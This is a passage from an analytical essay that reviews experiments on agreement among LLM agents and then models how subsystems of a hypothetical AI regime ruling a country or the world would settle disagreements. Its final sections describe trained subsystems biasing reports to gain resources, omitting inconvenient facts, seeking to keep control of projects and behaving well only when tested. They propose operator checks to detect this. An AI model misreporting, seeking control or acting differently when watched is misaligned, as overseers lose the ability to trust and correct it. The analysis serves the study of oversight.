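On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people. Human groups improved from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent with all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1.

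The agents used facts well once an agent had disclosed them, but they rarely asked what facts the others had. Larger groups did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67 per cent, while GPT-5-nano gained nothing from discussion. A model's accuracy when given all the facts did not reliably predict how well its groups would do.

These scores don't show how often groups fail in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually failed with partial information and usually solved with all of it. The agents also didn't know whether their information differed from the others', whereas Aumann's model assumes that each agent knows what kinds of evidence the others might have.

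### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

Agents can also agree on questions that have no correct answer. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups choosing between two meaningless options. Their preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the procedure. Each agent starts with a random option. One agent at a time then sees everyone else's current choice and chooses again, until each has had about ten turns. The agents have no memory of earlier turns, and nobody tells them to agree.

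The ten models came from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For all but GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks the first option fits the formula

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents who favour the first option minus the share who favour the second. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority.

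Suppose 60 per cent of a group favours the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent has a 60 per cent chance of picking that option, and the lead doesn't grow. If β is 3.75, a value that matches the speed at which GPT-4 Turbo groups reached agreement, the chance is 82 per cent, and a small accidental lead grows quickly.

Larger groups need a stronger pull toward the majority, β, to reach full agreement, because a single dissenter prevents it. When everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore average fewer than one dissenter only if β exceeds about (ln N)/2, which is 3.5 for 1,000 agents. But β tends to fall as groups grow, so for most models there is a group size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000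 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined. The preprint's timing results include only one full run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, so the evidence at that size comes mainly from the fitted formula.

The reason for the limit is unsettled. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, since models recognise a three-to-one majority at any group size but have more trouble detecting a slight majority in a large group. De Marzo and colleagues found no similar decline when they asked models only to count, and they attribute the effect to the social framing of the prompt.

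In either case, these agents agreed without a reason, since the other agents' choices began as random labels that carried no evidence, and nobody rewarded agreement. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study shows "a basic ingredient is in place" but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Failing to agree on a number

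With more than two options, copies of one model can fail to agree even when instructed to. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to settle on any whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every copy saw all the latest proposals and made a new one. Across several batches of ten runs, the copies agreed in 60 to 90 per cent of runs. A simple program that made every participant adopt the median of the 15 numbers would always produce agreement after one round.

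Anand and Pappas then added saboteurs, which pushed the numbers towards the extremes. An algorithm can guarantee agreement if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, but with only two saboteurs among 17 agents, the honest copies agreed in 0 to 80 per cent of runs, depending on the settings.

A filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the copies saw them restored agreement in nearly every run. Even without saboteurs, it raised the rate of agreement from six runs in ten to all ten. However, the filter might miss a saboteur that proposed more moderate numbers than these did. It also only makes the numbers match, so if the copies had been estimating a real quantity, it could have discarded the one proposal based on good evidence.

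*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports similar failures in hundreds of simulations of this kind of game. Agreement was unreliable even without saboteurs, and larger groups did worse. The agents had no stake in which number they agreed on, so conflicting preferences can't explain the failures.

### Debating logic puzzles

Debate can bring agents closer to the truth when they can check each other's reasoning. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) had teams of three agents solve puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). Each agent first proposed a role for every character. The team then discussed the characters one by one, and each agent could revise its answer after each one. A majority vote decided each role, and another model broke any ties.

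Wu, Li and Li used 100 puzzles for each arrangement. Teams solved 17 per cent of the puzzles with four characters before the debate and 69 per cent after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3 to 36 per cent. Some of this gain may come from the extra reasoning about each character, since the study compared the final answers with the agents' first answers and not with those of an agent that put in the same effort alone.

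The majority influenced agents whether or not it was right. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 34 per cent of cases and its smaller Flash-Lite version in as few as 3.6 per cent. These recoveries were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

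Three copies of GPT-5-nano did slightly worse than a mixed team of strong models. Three copies of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini gained almost nothing from a second round of debate, a different order of discussion, or seeing each other's confidence.

All the agents in a team saw the same puzzle, so they disagreed because of errors in reasoning rather than private evidence. Perfect Bayesians would have had the same answer before they spoke. The debates are therefore more relevant to Hanson's theorem about would-be Bayesians than to Aumann's theorem.

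### Majorities that change

A majority among agents may disappear in the next round. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematical question with 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one agent notices its mistake and switches to 13, which becomes the new majority. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, the wrong answer.

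Ruan and colleagues propose accepting an answer only after enough agents have supported it for several consecutive rounds. If two of the three agents must agree for two consecutive rounds, the system in the example stops in the third round and accepts 13. Groups of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 took an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on school-level arithmetic problems and 4.1 on harder competition problems.

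Waiting two rounds reduces the risk of stopping too early but doesn't remove it. The rule would have stopped Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's two perfect Bayesians at 1/4, before they moved to 3/4.

Ruan and colleagues also tested whether agents change their answers for good reasons. They had DeepSeek-R1 exchange solutions with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on 90 competition problems. Llama changed 70 of its answers, and its accuracy rose from 3 to 54 per cent. DeepSeek changed only 10, and its accuracy rose from 70 to 72 per cent. As the models moved towards agreement, they mostly moved towards the correct answers, because Llama followed DeepSeek much more than DeepSeek followed Llama.

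Their proof that answers never get worse also assumes that an agent who reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Llama read solutions of which 70 per cent were right but answered only 54 per cent of the problems correctly, so the assumption failed on at least 15 per cent of the problems.

### Agreement inside a model

An agent may say it agrees before its internal state fully reflects that agreement. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model personas on opposite sides of a choice and had them discuss it for ten rounds. They tested three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 300 scenarios per model from each of five sets. The choices concerned matters with no correct answer, such as management priorities.

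Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell agreement from disagreement using the model's internal activations as it stated its choice. Within a single conversation, the measure was too erratic to be useful, changing direction at more than half of the turns on average, so they pooled many conversations.

In the pooled data, a model that had just switched to its partner's side still differed internally from models that had agreed from the start. The difference shrank over the next three turns but didn't vanish. Models also hedged more after switching. These results are a reason to let a conversation continue after the first "I agree", but they don't prove that the stated agreement was insincere. The original persona stayed in the prompt and could have affected the internal measure by itself.

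Simhi and colleagues could predict the overall rate of agreement to within about 7 percentage points using only how often disagreeing pairs came to agree at the next turn and how often agreeing pairs came to disagree. The prediction used no information about the arguments. The copies came to agree more often as they talked, but because there was no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether they had good reason to.

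### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

When copies of a model answer the same question from the same text, their agreement shows how consistently the model gives one answer, and it may give a wrong answer just as consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected by asking models each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent of those cases that answer was wrong.

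Asking again usually didn't expose the mistakes. On 28 per cent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though participants wrote their own prompts. But for every model and set of questions that Ding examined, answers with more agreement were right somewhat more often.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate for two reasoners who judge whether claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both accept a false claim as

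p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what we would expect if the errors were independent, and the second comes from their correlation. Suppose half of all claims are false, and each reasoner misjudges 10 per cent of the false claims and 10 per cent of the true ones:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of jointly accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
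| 0 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

With a single reasoner, 10 per cent of the accepted claims are false. Adding a second reasoner with independent errors cuts this to 1.2 per cent, but adding one that makes exactly the same errors doesn't reduce it.

Using models from different developers does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of claims, using classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal state. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family and 8.9 per cent for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly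 higher for pairs from different families. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the number of independent votes k models are worth as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth only 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

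In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so agreement between models may not become more informative as they improve.

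*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. A correlation like this overstates the problem, because even perfect forecasters share errors when the outcome is uncertain. For example, two people who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will be wrong by the same amount however it lands.

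Most of these studies compared different models, and copies of one model probably share even more errors. Anthropic saw how alike copies can be when it started 30 agents on the same programming project and 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Giving copies different evidence makes their agreement more informative, but they may still misread it in the same way.

An engineer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

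### How the tests bear on Aumann's theorem

Aumann's theorem is a mathematical result about reasoners who meet its conditions, so none of these experiments could refute it. Nobody has shown that these agents meet the conditions, and the evidence on whether even a single model updates as a Bayesian is mixed. If the agents don't agree, at least one condition was not met, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement isn't evidence of Bayesian reasoning, because agents that follow the majority also end up agreeing.

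The hidden-information tests come closest to Aumann's setting, since the agents have different evidence about a question with a right answer. But the agents vote for options instead of stating probabilities, and they don't know how the facts were divided. Even perfect Bayesians can agree on a bad option if they exchange only recommendations. The low scores therefore show that the agents failed to pool their facts, but Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will pool them.

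The number game and the thousand-agent study are less relevant to agreement because neither gives the agents an uncertain event to estimate, so they have no posterior to agree on. Both test coordination, which Rubinstein's email game shows can fail even when beliefs almost match.

A closer test would give copies of a model private evidence drawn from a known distribution, tell all of them how it was drawn, and ask each for a probability after every message. The experimenter could then compare each answer with the exact Bayesian one. Chu and Shen's experiment had some of these features, but its agents didn't revise their probabilities in turn. The experimenter should also rerun the conversations, replacing the real announcements with misleading ones. If the agents converge just as readily when the numbers carry no information, they are copying each other rather than inferring what the others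 have seen.

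## Judging whether the parts of one AI regime would keep disagreeing about means

Suppose one AI system gains lasting power over a country or the whole world and governs through thousands of subsystems. One plans the electricity supply, another directs medical research and another forecasts harvests. The subsystems all have the same goals, but they receive different data, and some can compute far more than others. They could still disagree about means, that is, about which action best serves a goal they share. If such disagreements lasted, they could waste resources and might eventually divide the regime into factions.

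### Why one AI might act as one

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including internal ones. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks it might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies stopped internal challengers from emerging.

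A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, "need not be monolithic". It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might increase its internal diversity if that served its purposes. The definition therefore allows the parts to disagree, as long as one agency has the final say.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. They acknowledged that new experiences could occasionally shift AI systems' goals if those systems store their values as people seem to, as a mixture of many heuristics and intuitions.

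In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai makes an economic argument for unity. Companies stop growing partly because the people in them want different things and so can't rely on each other for honest information. A monopolist has the same problem with its customers. If it asked buyers what a product was worth to them, they would understate the value to get a lower price, so it sets one price for everybody and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Copies of one AGI with the same values could ask each other and get honest answers. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why such copies shouldn't run a whole economy, and he expects that a country organised this way could outcompete the others.

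*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, goes further and predicts that AI firms will preserve and share every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies. If they could do this without using any time or computing power, the copies would have no private evidence left to make them disagree.

### Shared goals and poor coordination

Hanson had already objected to an argument of this kind in a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman imagined groups of emulations (software copies of human minds) whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group would test copies for loyalty and delete them after a limited time, before their values could drift. Hanson replied that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination."

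Hanson also doubted that the parts' values would stay matched. Shulman seemed to picture values as a small file that every part of a large mind could easily store. Hanson thought they might be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so parts that adapted to different local conditions could come to want different things, and finding and correcting these differences might take a lot of resources. Using short-lived copies of a single mind avoids this drift but sacrifices specialisation, because the mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Deleting a copy also loses whatever it learned on the job and did not pass on, which matters for disagreements about means.

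Dai thinks an AGI could avoid this trade-off, since its copies could specialise and probably keep their values. He remained uncertain because of Hanson's general objection, but he could not find a list by Hanson of the other things that coordination depends on, and got no answer when he asked for one.

In the comments on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that parts of an AGI may have different information and skills, and that explaining a whole plan to every part may take a lot of resources. At the large companies where he had worked, the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, even though his goals didn't conflict with the company's. Dai proposed calling such obstacles "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences" and argued that an AGI could keep them low by running its divisions almost like separate companies, with a centre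 that stepped in only when coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to think that conflicting interests cause the larger losses.

The LessWrong post *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* takes the opposite side. In one of its examples, when customers call a car dealership, the salespeople don't know which cars the marketing department is advertising. Nobody is hiding the information, but the two departments sit apart and rarely talk, and the salespeople would need it in a different format anyway.

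Neither side has measured the costs. Both rely on experience with human organisations, where conflicting interests and missing information usually occur together, so it is hard to say how much of the costs would remain after removing only the conflicting interests.

The conditions for agreement supply much of the list that Dai was looking for. Subsystems with the same goal may lack a common prior, know little about what kind of data the others have, run out of time to talk, or distrust each other's calculations. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai suggests that AIs with different goals could merge by combining their utility functions, the formulas that score outcomes. That doesn't help subsystems that share a goal, because they already have the same utility function and disagree about probabilities instead.

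### When subsystems simplify the world differently

A subsystem with a small computing budget has to leave things out, and two subsystems may leave out different things. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, studied reasoners of this kind. Each reasoner has a model, the set of facts she considers relevant to some event. She knows from unlimited past records how often the event follows each combination of those facts, and she ignores everything else. All the reasoners share the same prior. For example, one stock analyst might look only at a firm's finances and another only at its past share prices.

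The paper's simplest illustration has two yes-or-no facts. All four combinations are equally likely, and the event happens only if both answers are yes. To adapt this to subsystems, suppose a plan works only if the software is compatible and the power supply holds. Alice considers only software, and she knows from her records that plans with compatible software work half the time. Bob considers only power, and he knows from his records that plans with reliable power also work half the time.

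If the software is compatible but the power will fail, Alice says 1/2 and Bob says 0. Alice stays at 1/2 even if Bob tells her the power will fail, because her model treats power as irrelevant. If both facts are favourable, they agree on 1/2, although the plan is certain to work.

Mailath and Samuelson proved that talking won't bring such reasoners to a common belief unless the differences between their models are trivial. The right answer will often lie outside the range of their opinions. For example, both might give a plan a 1/2 chance of success when it can't fail. But if their models overlap enough, the reasoners end up with similar beliefs, even if each also has some odd ideas of her own.

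These results assume that each reasoner is certain of her model. If Alice checked her forecasts against Bob's, she would notice that plans never work when she says 1/2 and he says 0, and always work when both say 1/2. She would correct both mistakes by becoming conversation-calibrated, even if she never learned why power matters. So these disagreements should fade as results come in for decisions that a regime makes thousands of times, such as how to route electricity. They may persist for one-off decisions, such as whether to move most of its computing into space.

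### What a difference in beliefs costs

Many lasting disagreements would do little harm. Suppose that Alice and Bob must choose one plan from a list, and that the values they place on each plan differ by at most ε. If Alice accepts Bob's favourite, she loses at most 2ε by her own estimate. Write a for her favourite, b for his, and V_A and V_B for the values each assigns. Then

V_A(b) ≥ V_B(b) − ε ≥ V_B(a) − ε ≥ V_A(a) − 2ε.

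The outer steps use the limit on how far their values differ, and the middle step uses the fact that Bob likes b at least as much as a.

For example, suppose they are choosing a site for a power station, and they score each site from 0 to 1:

| Site | Alice's value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| South | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Their scores differ by 0.05 for each site, so neither can lose more than 0.10 by giving way. Alice would lose 0.09 by accepting South, and Bob would lose 0.01 by accepting North. They could argue about the site for years, but they would lose little by building on either one. If their scores were far apart, they might lose a great deal by giving way, but they would also have much more reason to keep exchanging evidence.

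The ε here measures value, so a tiny disagreement about the chance of a disaster can still matter a great deal. If the disaster would destroy a million units of value, estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 give expected losses that differ by 900 units.

Small losses can also add up. If Alice gives way 1,000 times and loses 0.09 each time, she has lost 90 by her own estimate, which may be enough to make her want a different arrangement. The limit also concerns each side's own estimate, so it gives no protection if both are badly wrong about a plan.

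### When to stop talking

More talk narrows the gap in beliefs but takes time and computing power that the regime could use for something else. The following calculation illustrates how to weigh the narrower gap against the resources used. It assumes that Alice and Bob share a correct prior, honestly report their exact estimates under the standard protocol, and revise them without error.

The mean squared gaps in Aaronson's proof add up to at most 1, so stopping at a step chosen at random in advance from the first T steps gives an expected squared gap of at most 1/T.

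Now suppose that a gap costs S times its square, so S is the cost of the largest possible gap, and that each message costs c. If we budget for all T messages, the total cost is at most

S/T + cT.

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(S/c). The table uses S = 1,000,000. The typical gap is the square root of the limit on the mean squared gap.

| Cost of a message | Best T | Typical gap, at most | Total cost, at most |
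|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 200,000 |

If the loss from sending each message becomes 100 times as large, the best number of messages falls only tenfold. If even the largest gap would cause a smaller loss than sending one message, the formula gives a T below 1, and the two shouldn't start talking.

The figures are somewhat cautious. On average, Alice and Bob would stop about halfway through the T steps and send only half the messages in the budget. Counting only those raises the best T for messages that use few resources from 1,000 to about 1,400. But the variance gives a tighter limit of 1/4 on the sum of the gaps, which lowers the best T for the full budget to 500.

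The assumption that loss grows with the square of the gap matters more. It suits decisions that the regime can adjust by degrees, such as how much grain to store, where a small misjudgment does very little harm. In a choice between two plans, the loss may instead grow in direct proportion to the gap. The total is then at most S/√T + cT, and this bound is smallest when T = (S/2c)^(2/3). For S = 1,000,000 and c = 1, that is about 6,300 messages and a typical gap of at most 0.013.

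The assumption that every message takes the same resources is also doubtful. Imitating a perfect Bayesian takes more computation with each round, which would favour stopping earlier. The formula also penalises the gap between Alice's and Bob's estimates, but what matters to the regime is the gap between its action and the best one. Alice and Bob could close the first gap completely and still have a false consensus.

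### Letting one subsystem decide

Some disagreement will usually remain when discussion ends, and the regime still has to act. If Alice and Bob each control part of the action, even a tiny disagreement can lead to a large loss. The LessWrong post *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* describes two players who choose X or Y at the same time. Each gets 1 if both choose X, some amount u if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. They can talk only before each observes u with a small independent error.

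The obvious plan, choosing Y whenever u looks greater than 1, can fail even when the players want exactly the same thing and their estimates of u never differ by more than 0.02. Suppose the errors are at most 0.01 and equally likely to be high or low, and u is exactly 1. Each player then chooses Y half the time, so they fail to match half the time and their average payoff drops from 1 to 1/2. The 2ε limit doesn't apply to this loss because it rests on the assumption that one side gives way.

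They can reduce the damage by agreeing on a rule in advance. For instance, they could pick a shared threshold at random between 0.9 and 1.1 and choose Y only if u looks higher than that. They would choose differently only when the threshold fell between their two observations. If u is 1 and the errors are spread evenly, this happens about 3 per cent of the time. But they will sometimes both choose an option that is worse by up to about 0.1.

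The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such rules in their theory of teams, which they were already developing in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). A team's members have common interests and common prior beliefs, but they control different decisions and may see different information. The theory is about who should receive which information, who should make which decision, and what each member should do for each possible observation. A good rule coordinates the members' actions even though their probabilities differ when they act. Under the simplest rule, one member decides and the others carry out the decision.

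The loss from letting one member decide depends on how much that member knows. In the earlier example, Alice has 3 observations of a quantity and Bob has 99. Suppose the regime must set something equal to that quantity, such as the output of a power station, and its loss is the squared error. If Bob's calculation is exact, the expected loss is 0.010 when he decides from his own data. It is 0.25, or 25 times as large, when Alice decides from hers without hearing from Bob.

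They may still disagree about Bob's reliability. Suppose each reports an average to the other, and Alice thinks Bob's has an error with variance 0.5 while Bob thinks it has none. The expected losses are:

| Who decides, after hearing from the other | If Bob's average is exact | If its error has variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, who discounts Bob's average | 0.114 | 0.168 |
| Bob, who trusts his average | 0.010 | 0.472 |

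Alice and Bob would each rather decide alone. Bob thinks putting Alice in charge raises the expected loss from 0.010 to 0.114, and Alice thinks putting Bob in charge raises it from 0.168 to 0.472. A third party can choose between them without settling the dispute. Bob should decide unless the chance that Alice is right about his errors is above about 25 per cent. If Alice accepts this rule, the regime acts on a single number even though she still believes a different one.

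Putting somebody in charge doesn't remove the need to communicate. Bedaywi and colleagues compare Charlie, the onlooker who chooses the action, to a command centre for a swarm of drones. They note that letting one of the informed parties choose instead makes only a small difference to how much communication is needed. A central planner who receives poor summaries will make poor decisions. They add that a single agent faces the same problem over time, because it must choose which findings to keep for its future self. A regime's present decision-maker could therefore know less than its predecessor did.

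### Subsystems with their own rewards

So far, Alice and Bob have reported honestly because they want the same thing, but training may not produce shared goals. The economist Theodore Groves observed in an article on incentives in teams that employees far down the hierarchy of a large organisation may pursue goals quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders lack the information to monitor them. Shah raised a similar problem for AI systems made up of separate services, each optimised for its own task, and Dai agreed that the services would probably have conflicting interests.

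Suppose Bob runs a research project and knows what share, m, of the regime's spare computing power would be best for the regime to give it. Alice, who allocates the computing power, knows only that m is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She wants to give the project m, but Bob wants it to get m + 0.05, because his training rewarded him for his own project's results. Each loses in proportion to the square of the difference between the share Alice chooses and the share they want.

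If Alice believed whatever number Bob reported, he would add 0.05 to it. If she subtracted 0.05, he would add 0.10, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that such a sender can credibly reveal only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a bias of b, the number of intervals is at most the largest whole number N for which

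2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05, N is 3. Bob can in effect say that m is "low" (below 0.13), "middling" (from 0.13 to 0.47) or "high" (above 0.47), and Alice responds with the midpoint of that interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. With these boundaries, Bob has no reason to lie. When m is just below 0.47, for example, his ideal share is just below 0.52, which is slightly closer to 0.30 than to 0.73. The higher intervals have to be wider, or he would exaggerate.

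| Bias | Distinguishable messages, at most | Typical error if Alice decides | Typical error if Bob decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

With a bias of 0.25, Alice learns nothing from Bob's report. With smaller biases, far more information is lost than the size of the bias might suggest. In each row, the regime does better if Bob takes the share he wants, because the only loss then comes from his bias. But this holds only if Alice knows that his bias is small. If it might be large, or might grow once he controls the resources, letting him decide is riskier than relying on his vague reports.

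Giving Alice her own evidence might not solve the problem. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that under squared losses like these, a decision-maker's private information can make the expert's reports less informative. The exact numbers in the table also depend on all values of m being equally likely. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) gives approximations for small biases in more general cases.

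The model describes a single report that Alice can't check. An AI regime could check Bob's report by inspecting his data, rerunning his calculations or finding out later how much computing power the project needed. It could also reward him for the results of the whole system, which would remove his reason to exaggerate but make it harder to tell during training which of his actions had helped. A trained subsystem also may not behave like the model's strategic expert. It may overestimate its needs without intending to mislead, because training rewarded high estimates.

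### When a dispute has moved from means to goals

Watching what subsystems choose is not enough to tell whether they disagree about means or goals. Bob might back a plan that would expand his own project because he thinks the plan is likely to succeed, or because he values the expansion more than the others do.

An operator can tell these explanations apart by asking the subsystems to rank outcomes with no uncertainty. Suppose one outcome provides 90 units of electricity with a small reserve, and the other provides 80 with a large reserve. Subsystems with the same goal should rank these the same way, whatever data they have seen. If they don't, and they have understood the descriptions the same way, their goals differ.

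The operator should also offer the subsystems choices with known odds, such as 50 units for certain or a coin toss for 100. Two subsystems can rank every certain outcome identically and still choose differently because one is more willing to take risks. They would then disagree about plans even if they assigned identical probabilities, and no evidence about the plans would settle the disagreement.

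The operator can also test this by having Alice and Bob read the same data and check each other's calculations, which should usually shrink a dispute about means. If their probabilities become almost equal but their recommendations stay as far apart as before, the operator should suspect that their goals differ, because the probabilities can't explain the gap. Probabilities that stay apart are weaker evidence of different goals, since honest estimates can differ when priors or models do.

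Estimates that change with rewards are more informative. Suppose Bob gives a plan an 80 per cent chance of success when his project will get the credit and 60 per cent when Alice's will, even though the same third subsystem would carry it out in both cases. Nothing relevant to the plan's success has changed, so the difference would show that Bob's reward affects his reports. It would not show whether he is misleading the operator or has come to believe his own exaggeration.

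Bob's track record is harder to interpret, because even an honest subsystem will tend to be too optimistic about the plans it proposes. It picks the plans that look best to it, and some of those look good only by mistake. The operator should therefore have Bob forecast randomly chosen plans, including some that would benefit his project and some that wouldn't. If he is accurate about the plans that don't benefit his project but consistently too optimistic about those that do, the way he picks plans can't explain his optimism.

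An omission alone is also weak evidence that an agent is hiding something, because agents in the hidden-information tests often failed to mention important facts they had no motive to hide. It would be more suspicious if Bob reliably passed on facts that supported his project and left out equally important facts that counted against it.

The 2ε limit suggests a test of Bob's behavior after a decision. If he reports values within 0.05 of Alice's for every plan, he should expect to lose no more than 0.10 when she overrules him. If he then uses up resources worth 0.30 to delay her plan, either he didn't report his real estimates or he wants something the shared goal leaves out, such as keeping control of the project. The operator would learn most from cases when Bob didn't know anyone was checking, since a subsystem with its own goals would have good reason to behave well during a test.
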